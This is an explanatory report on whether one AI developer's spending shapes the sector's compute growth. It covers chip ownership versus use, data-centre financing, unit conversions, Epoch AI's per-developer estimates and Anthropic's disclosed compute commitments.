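# Whether one AI developer's spending can shape the compute trajectory of the whole sector

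## Who pays for AI computing capacity and who uses it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models train and run them on specialised chips in large data centres. The industry calls this resource "compute", which can mean either the capacity of the chips or the amount of calculation done with them. Frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable models, include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Most of the world's AI chips belong to an overlapping group called the hyperscalers, which own very large data centres and include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip ownership, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. When either company decides to spend more, a series of other firms has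 to build the new capacity. Those firms have their own lenders and delivery times, so one developer's influence on the whole sector depends a good deal on how they react.

### From the developer's payment to the chip factory

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity. Anthropic's compute bill came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), an analysis of the company's stock-market prospectus. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense as the capacity becomes available, so a contract signed today may add little to its recorded expenses for a year or more. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for capacity it expects to come online from 2027.

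Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and make up any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing, in tranches that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity. Some of the money Anthropic spends with Amazon may therefore come from Amazon.

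The cloud provider typically owns the chips. It pays for them up front, as capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets), and recovers the cost by renting them out over several years. Hyperscalers increasingly borrow to do this. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), puts their bond issuance at more than $100 billion in 2025. It also describes an arrangement in which a separate company borrows to buy or build a data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler, which keeps most of the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Meta financed a site in Louisiana this way. The separate company owes the $30 billion and repays it from Meta's long-term lease payments, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. In such joint ventures, a private credit firm (a lender outside the banking system) often holds the majority stake and the hyperscaler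 a minority, while a project company under them owns the land and the servers, according to *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, from the law firm White & Case.

Vantage Data Centers, a specialist builder, has campuses under way in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle expects to lease and use for OpenAI's work. JPMorgan Chase and Mitsubishi UFJ led $38 billion of loans for the campuses, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle's AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*. OpenAI's payments to Oracle thus help cover Oracle's rent, which services Vantage's debt. Lenders know how much they depend on OpenAI. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* describes another Oracle project that pays 7.5% interest over nearly two decades. The case for it rests on Oracle's backlog of contracted but not yet earned revenue, which stood at $553 billion. A significant share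 of that backlog comes from OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough estimates of one to two years to build a data centre, and two to three years to build a very large one or the power plant to supply it. Electricity suppliers usually finance and own the power plants and lines, though some data centres have their own generators. The need for power also limits where companies can build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that companies favour states such as Texas, which have abundant natural gas and lighter regulation.

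Computing hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a finished data center, or $30 billion of every $44 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*. Much of that money goes to chip designers, above all Nvidia, whose chips mostly reach OpenAI and Anthropic through cloud providers. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies this company as very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. An order for tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year to arrive.

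Chip designers have also begun to take on some of the risk that their customers won't pay. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a UA.News article relaying a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. That company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom will bear part of the loss if Anthropic fails to pay. Leasing particular machines would be closer to owning them than buying a cloud service is.

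The factories that make processors and memory are at the far end of the supply chain and are the slowest part of it to expand. According to estimates by the broker Bernstein that appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, chip foundries, memory makers and the suppliers of factory equipment each receive about 3 to 4% of what a data centre costs. The manufacturers own their plants and finance expansion themselves. A major upgrade takes about two years and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five, so they have to judge years in advance whether orders will last.

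### Owning, renting and using

To compare capital expenditure with yearly rent, analysts convert the lump sum into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the annual cost of capital and n is the life of the asset in years. Epoch AI, in a model of a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, so $100 of servers costs the owner $24 a year. With electricity and other running costs included, the modelled site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That figure rises to $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they stay useful for seven.

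Building the same site costs roughly $39 billion, after adjusting the $44 billion above to the same definition of a gigawatt. A year's cost is then between a fifth and a quarter of the initial outlay. If rent is close to the owner's cost, a developer that signs for $1 billion a year of newly built capacity may therefore lead others to invest $4 billion or $5 billion up front. This is easy to miss when comparing a developer's annual rent with the hyperscalers' annual capex.

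Counting AI chips by owner and by user also gives different results, and Epoch AI publishes estimates of both kinds. A chip that Anthropic rents from Google counts as Google's in the ownership estimates and as Anthropic's in the usage estimates, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips but share them with advertising systems and, at Google, with cloud customers. Some chips are hard to assign under any rule. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not control and cannot switch to research. Including those chips might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

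A developer can double its computing capacity without enlarging its largest training run, if the new chips all go to serving customers or to small experiments. Compute use is usually divided into training and inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Denain and Wu, two researchers writing for Epoch AI, consider that division too simple, because a model's final training run comes only after a long series of experiments, test runs and unreleased models. R&D compute covers all of this work, including the final run. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

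The compute stock is all the chips in existence, or in operation, at a given date, while yearly additions are the chips suppliers deliver in twelve months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the chips in it at the end of the year were less than a year old. A company's share of the stock can therefore differ widely from its share of the latest additions. Because each year's deliveries add to the stock, it can also keep growing for years after capital spending levels off.

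Even the size of the stock depends on whether it includes all chips sold or only those running. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (a unit explained below) by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Each developer's share of the total depends heavily on which figure is used.

### The units and how they mislead

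A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, and training compute is the total number of these steps that go into one model. It can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips working for two months at 30% of peak perform on the order of 10^24 FLOP. This amount of work is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A figure for a final training run leaves out the experiments that led up to it.

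**H100-equivalents.** Chips differ so much that a plain count means little. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform 1,979 trillion such operations a second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents (H100e). Because the unit measures only peak speed, two chips with the same rating may do different amounts of useful work, depending on their memory, the network between them and the software. Sources also define the unit differently. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of AI development, uses "total processing performance", a measure from American export rules that also accounts for the number format, so its figures for some chips may differ from Epoch AI's.

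Developers and builders often state computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, but the figure may cover only the processors, the servers, all the computing equipment or the whole facility. Epoch AI estimates that servers at a typical modern site draw 1.53 times as much power as the processors inside them. Networking and other computing equipment raise that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by a further 1.4. Multiplied together, these factors come to 2.44, so a one-gigawatt facility holds only about 0.41 gigawatts of processors. OpenAI has put its capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts without making clear what that covers. Epoch AI thinks it most likely meant computing equipment, before cooling. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, while its computing capacity more than quadrupled.

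Dollar figures are a poor measure of computing capacity because the same money passes through several companies' accounts. OpenAI's rent appears as Oracle's revenue, and the chips behind it appear as capital spending for Oracle and sales for Nvidia, so adding these figures together counts the capacity more than once. Headline commitments are an even worse measure. In the autumn of 2026, the press gave several totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential version of the prospectus, gave a total of at least $518 billion with six partners. Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the public version and got $782 to $807 billion, and UA.News later gave $895.4 billion, with commitments running to 2045. Part of the rise reflects new contracts, but the totals also mix guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates.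 One of the largest items, up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, is a contract that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

### Three meanings of "shaping the trajectory"

The claim that one developer shapes the sector's growth may mean that the developer uses a large part of all AI compute, or of the chips that suppliers add in a year. It may instead mean that the sector would have built less if the developer had spent less, or that the developer determines how large the biggest training runs become and when they take place.

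Epoch AI credits OpenAI with launching the compute boom through ChatGPT, and also estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Both claims may well be true. The low share means that others use most of the chips, but it does not indicate how many of those chips anyone would have ordered without ChatGPT.

An invented case shows that one of these claims can be true of a developer while the others are false. Suppose the world has 10 million H100e in operation and a developer called Alder uses 2 million of them, a fifth of the total. Chip factories are running at full capacity, and other buyers are waiting. If Alder had taken only 1 million, those buyers would have taken the other million at once, and the world total would still be 10 million. Alder uses nearly all its chips to serve customers, and its largest training run occupies 100,000 H100e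 for a hundred days. At 30% of peak speed, that makes about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A rival, Birch, has only 600,000 H100e but uses 500,000 of them for a single run of the same length, which is five times as large. The claim about size is true of Alder, but the other two are not. Birch has done the largest training run with 6% of the world's chips, though whether it sets the pace for others depends on whether they would have trained at that scale anyway.

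The causal claim requires an estimate of what the whole sector would have built had this developer spent less. One way to express the answer is to divide the fall in the sector's total capacity by the cut in the developer's own. In Alder's case the ratio is zero, because other buyers take over all of the million it gives up. If they took over only 400,000 and suppliers never built the rest, the ratio would be 0.6. The ratio can also exceed one. If nobody took over any of Alder's million and its rivals, seeing less competition, cancelled another 300,000 of their own, the total would fall by 1.3 million and the ratio would be 1.3.

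These numbers are hard to interpret without specifying what "spent less" means. If a developer never signs a contract, its supplier may build nothing, but if the developer withdraws after construction has started, somebody else will probably use the data centre. The effect also depends on where investors put their money instead, since those who did not fund Alder might have funded Birch. It can also change with when the total is measured. Existing factories will make almost all of next year's chips, but a lasting fall in orders could prevent a new factory from opening in five years.

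## How large one developer is beside the sector

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity year by year. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips, so OpenAI's use can be compared with the world total.

### From gigawatts to chips

The conversion for 2025 starts from OpenAI's figure of 1,900 megawatts, which Epoch AI treats as the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI allows for rounding and errors in that figure, and for a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities. The adjusted median is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291.

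Converting that power into computing capacity requires an estimate of which chips it ran. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips and reportedly rented them on contracts lasting several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that OpenAI kept its older chips, and that each year's additions had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier. The mix affects the result considerably. An H100, together with its share of the server and network, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt can run about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's mixed fleet averages roughly 890 H100e per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total. The same method gives 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023 and 386,000 for the end of 2024, so the total grew about seventeenfold over two years.

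OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divides by the cost of renting one H100e for a year (the hourly price times 8,760 hours). The result for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the estimate from power, though with a wider interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The result for the end of 2024 is 506,000 H100e, about a third above the estimate from power. OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 is therefore better established than the amount it added during the year, which is 1.36 million H100e when estimated from power and about 1.13 million when estimated from cloud spending.

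### Five developers

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for five developers. The last column below shows each median as a share of 16 million H100e, the world's working stock if installation takes three months.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
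| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI has the highest median, but its interval overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's, so it may not have been the largest user. Together the five account for about 38% of the working stock.

The main evidence on Anthropic comes from a competitor's memo to investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI widens the interval around its estimate because OpenAI may have been biased. Epoch assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that yields about 750 H100e per megawatt. The total is plausible because one site, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e.

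Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI also suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly towards the end of the year, and the prospectus figures reported by Tom's Hardware fit that explanation. They show compute costs of $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, so if the two sources count the same things, about two-thirds of the year's spending fell in the second half.

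SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because most of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which SpaceX has described in detail. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 H100e, which allows for the chance that part of another group of chips was already running.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs as especially uncertain. Estimates of how many chips their parent companies own are fairly good, but neither parent publishes how much of its computing goes to its AI lab. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said that around half of its AI computing serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers of the Gemini models, and 57%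 of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of the running chips, with a plausible range from a third to two-thirds.

Outside estimates don't settle the matter. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of Google's computing capacity. Training falls outside Google Cloud, so this would leave only about a tenth of Google's total capacity for everything else in the non-cloud half, from advertising systems to the consumer version of Gemini. Epoch AI points out that the 40% figure is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement.

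The estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess. The company had about 1.7 million H100e running, and used many of them for the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assigns about half to the AI lab, with a range from 33% to 80%. It calls this assumption "vibe-sy" and bases it partly on passing remarks in a podcast. Adding about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity brings the lab's total to about a million.

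### OpenAI's share of the stock and of its growth

OpenAI's share of the world's compute stock at the end of 2025 differs across the three totals. The table shows OpenAI's share of each total, its share of the year's additions, and how fast the stock would have grown without OpenAI's additions. It assumes that the world stock tripled during 2025 under each definition.

| World stock, end of 2025 | OpenAI's share of stock | OpenAI's share of 2025 additions | World growth without OpenAI's additions |
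|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e sold | 9% | 10% | 2.8 times |
| 16 million running (three-month installation) | 11% | 13% | 2.7 times |
| 12 million running (six-month installation) | 15% | 17% | 2.7 times |

The 15% figure is probably too high. If chips take six months to install, OpenAI would also have had fewer of the newest ones at the end of the year, lowering its own total. Epoch AI finds that uncertainty about the delay can multiply OpenAI's estimated capacity by between 0.83 and 1.16. The lower factor gives 1.45 million H100e, or 12% of 12 million. The uncertainty in OpenAI's own capacity matters about as much. With the world total held at 16 million, the 90% interval for OpenAI's share runs from 8% to 14%.

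The world total is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up the large majority of global capacity. Including other designers' chips would slightly lower every developer's share.

If the world's stock tripled in a year to 20 million H100e, it started at 6.67 million. OpenAI added 1.36 million. Without those chips, the stock would have reached 18.64 million, or 2.8 times its starting level. If the stock instead grew from 4 million to 12 million, removing OpenAI's chips lowers growth to 2.66 times. Because the stock triples every year, the world would have reached the same total only three to six weeks later without them. Removing Anthropic's additions as well, about 0.98 million H100e, lowers growth to between 2.4 and 2.65 times.

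This is an accounting result, not a causal one. It assumes that nobody else would have used the chips OpenAI gave up or changed their own plans. That sets the ratio introduced earlier (the fall in the sector's capacity divided by the cut in the developer's own) at one. For OpenAI's absence to have reduced growth from 3 times to 2.5 times, the ratio would have to be between about 1.5 and 2.5, depending on which world total is used, so other companies would have had to cut back heavily too.

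### The same comparison in dollars

OpenAI looks much smaller in the usual financial comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* put the four companies' combined 2025 capex at $410 billion. OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending is 4% of that.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion when he gave testimony. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up four large technology companies' own forecasts for the year, as of late October, and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. OpenAI's $50 billion would equal about 7% of that total. The four companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to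 spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers in 2027 goes up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Both percentages understate OpenAI's weight because they compare a year's rent with the full price of the assets. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $39 billion to build. At that price, the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI added in 2025 would have cost about $51 billion, which is 12% of the four companies' capex, or three times the share calculated from rent. If OpenAI's figures referred to whole facilities, it would have added about 0.93 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the share would fall to 9%.

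OpenAI's bills also show that its rent was well above the owner's cost. Its capacity averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 gigawatts over 2025, so it paid about $13 billion or $14 billion per gigawatt that year. Epoch AI's model puts the cost of owning and running a gigawatt at $8.5 billion a year. At the prices OpenAI paid, $1 billion of yearly rent corresponds to nearly $3 billion of construction. If rent only covered the owner's cost, it would correspond to $4 billion or $5 billion.

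The 12% figure still compares two slightly different groups of assets. Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, own part of OpenAI's capacity, but the $410 billion doesn't include their spending. Adding it would lower OpenAI's share. The $410 billion does include the four companies' spending on things unrelated to AI, and removing that would raise the share. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026. The 12% falls within the 10 to 17% of new chips calculated above, but this is weak confirmation because both calculations start from OpenAI's gigawatts.

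A similar calculation for 2026 has to rely on forecasts. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Reaching that level would cost between $121 billion and $160 billion at the same price per gigawatt, or 17 to 22% of the four companies' planned capex. Adding Oracle and SpaceX to the total would lower that share to roughly 13 to 18%. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) gives third-quarter capex of $230 billion for the four companies and Oracle, which implies that Oracle spent roughly $20 billion that quarter. SpaceX planned to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

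Capex totals can count some capacity twice and leave other capacity out. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that late deliveries of third-party capacity had held down the company's capex. Microsoft's total therefore seems to include some capacity that other firms build for it, so adding those firms' capex could count the same equipment twice. Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas, by contrast, are expected to cost $41 billion, but Meta has committed to invest only 20% of that, so most of the construction may never appear in its capex.

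Published totals differ even for a single quarter. For the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion for the four companies, and Finance.ua gives $207 billion. Most of the difference is in Amazon's figure, where Fitzgerald includes finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). This gap hardly affects OpenAI's share, which depends far more on whether rent or construction cost is counted.

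### Owners, users and partners' clouds

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The 71% already includes the chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft and Oracle, so adding OpenAI's 11% would count them twice.

OpenAI's share of use rose over much the same period, from about 7% of the working stock at the end of 2024 to about 11% a year later. The growing concentration of ownership may therefore partly reflect demand from developers that own almost no compute. The hyperscalers' share of ownership doesn't show how much they would have built for other customers.

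Chips can also move between developers without changing the world total. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 280,000 H100e. That is nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but the chips were already running before the deal. Counting them under both SpaceXAI and Anthropic would show growth that had not happened. The growth calculation for OpenAI has a related weakness, because Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were newly sold. If some were older chips that Microsoft had previously rented to others, OpenAI contributed less to the growth of the world stock than its own growth suggests.

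It is also unclear whether a developer's compute should include the chips its cloud partners use to run its models for their own customers. The estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses this way. If they add a quarter, the high estimate mentioned earlier, OpenAI would have 2.18 million H100e, or 14% of a working stock of 16 million. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that they could add at most half. Anthropic's total already includes most such chips, because Anthropic pays for the computing and records all of the revenue. They make up about a tenth of its compute.

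The published figures make Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both totals used the same definition. By the median estimates, Anthropic used 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Leaving partners' services out of both totals lowers this to about 61%, and including them in both could lower it to about 55%.

The better definition depends on the purpose. OpenAI can't move Microsoft's chips to a training run, so they don't indicate how large its next model might be. But there is a good case for including them when estimating what OpenAI causes others to build, since Microsoft installed at least some of those chips to serve OpenAI's models. Under an agreement the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue from them.

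### Evidence since September 2026

Epoch AI's estimates by developer stop at December 2025. Later evidence covers spending and the world total, and suggests that the ranking has been changing quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that it has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic may thus have gone from spending less than half as much as OpenAI in 2025 to roughly three-quarters as much, though OpenAI's spending in the third quarter could have been well above its average.

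Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, dates that period from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. This growth is somewhat slower than the tripling in 2025, but sales are still growing fast enough to make any count of the stock out of date within months. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

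Li's headline figure is instead for the capacity to serve AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. It grew 4.6 times over the same year. Serving agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which H100-equivalents don't measure. iXBT reports that by mid-2026 Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing speed but about 73% of its capacity to serve agents. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips already made up most of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI may therefore have held a larger share of the world's capacity to serve agents than of its H100-equivalents. The new measure is still theoretical. In a test with one model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips reached only about half of the calculated output. That shortfall would change OpenAI's share only if it differed between types of chip.

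## How a developer's contracts lead others to build

A developer that uses a tenth of the world's working AI chips can still lead others to build a lot, because it contracts for many years of capacity at once. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and by November it had promised its suppliers about $900 billion. How much gets built because of these contracts depends on how firmly they bind the developer, who will lend against them, and whether the developer earns enough to keep paying.

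### From signature to working chips

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). At the same time, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more.

Once a customer signs, the supplier adds the guaranteed payments to its contract backlog, which companies report to investors as "remaining performance obligations". American accounting rules limit this figure to what the customer is bound to pay. It excludes options to buy more capacity, and if the customer can leave a contract without penalty, it includes little more than the payments due over the notice period.

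The supplier then raises money. A company as large as Amazon can borrow on its general credit, and a growing backlog helps persuade bondholders that new data centres will pay for themselves. A company created for a single project has little to offer except the contract, so lenders look closely at who has promised to pay and for how long. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have arranged $71 billion of debt for companies of this kind, according to the trade publication Forkast. Each company buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt.

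With funding in place, the owner orders chips, electrical equipment and power. The delays described earlier, from half a year for chips to as long as three years for the largest sites, start with these orders. The banks that agreed in October 2026 to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic expect deliveries to start in 2027. Anthropic has reserved other capacity that should come online between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report. Until the capacity is online, the owner and its lenders mostly bear the cost.

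Suppliers sometimes build before a developer signs a contract. Amazon's campus in Indiana was already running hundreds of thousands of chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025, months before the ten-year contract. Part of the $100 billion therefore pays for sites that Amazon had already built or begun. Anthropic is also responding to demand from its own customers. It said its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026, and described its agreement with Google and Broadcom that month as a way to keep up with that growth.

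### Guaranteed payments and announced plans

Suppose a developer intends to spend $1 billion a year on capacity for seven years. If it merely announces the plan, a supplier that builds for it has no claim on the money. If it signs a take-or-pay contract, a lender can work out what the payments are worth today:

value = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Here A is the yearly payment, r the interest rate and n the number of years. The fraction is the reciprocal of the capital recovery factor given earlier. At 7.5%, the rate on the Oracle project described earlier, seven yearly payments of $1 billion are worth about $5.3 billion today. Electricity and other running costs use up part of that, and lenders rarely advance the full value of a contract, but the remainder can still pay for a large building project. If the developer could cancel on 90 days' notice, the lender could count on only about $250 million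 at any moment.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, come close to this last case. Their maximum of $120.5 billion, spread evenly from mid-2026 through 2029, comes to about $34 billion a year. Once the right to cancel begins, only the 90-day notice period is firm, which is roughly $8.5 billion. SpaceX can accept these terms more easily than a new builder could, because at least some of the chips were already running at Colossus.

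In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the capacity was installed. Two months later, Nvidia warned its shareholders that the two companies might never reach a final agreement, so a lender could not have counted on income from the 10 gigawatts.

Even a binding contract may guarantee payment for much less than its headline capacity. The final version of Anthropic's contract with Amazon commits Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. That is about a quarter of the $42.5 billion a year that 5 gigawatts would cost Amazon at Epoch AI's modelled cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. The gap is narrower than this suggests because the capacity will arrive in stages and Amazon's own Trainium chips are probably cheaper than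 the hardware in the model. But if Amazon builds all 5 gigawatts, it will be relying heavily on Anthropic spending more than the minimum, or on other customers.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic left the total of its compute commitments blank in its first public prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. The total was $895.4 billion in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, which compares the successive versions. A further amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

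The earlier press totals were much lower, mainly because they covered fewer contracts.

| Document | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, reported in September | At least $518 billion | Six partners, over about a decade |
| First public prospectus, 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity |
| First amendment, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases running to 2045, without a further $150–175 billion that has no fixed price |
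| Later amendment, 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases, much of the spending running to 2045 |

The amounts in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* add up almost exactly to the $518 billion. Google was to receive at least $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion, and leases connected with Broadcom came to about $161.2 billion. With as much as $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and about $20 billion for the chip company AMD, the total is $518.2 billion. The first four items make up 80% of that total, which matches the share that Anthropic told investors it could not cancel or would owe regardless of use.

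The $518 billion left out some suppliers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies that were not among the six partners.

The range of $542 billion to $567 billion is harder to interpret. UA.News dates the $417 billion of agreements to the end of 2025, but Anthropic did not make its ten-year commitment to Amazon until April 2026. Either the date is wrong or the sum omits some of the largest contracts. The range also includes reserved capacity, which the November totals appear to exclude. Including it would raise the first amendment's total to between $1,045 billion and $1,070 billion. The jump from $567 billion to $895 billion in one week was thus mostly a change in what the total covered.

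New and larger contracts account for some of the increase since September. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* lists the October amounts as about $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Those four contracts had grown by $53 billion since the draft, including $36 billion for cancellable SpaceX capacity. The $63 billion Broadcom deal, which Anthropic announced on the day of the first public filing, may account for more of the increase.

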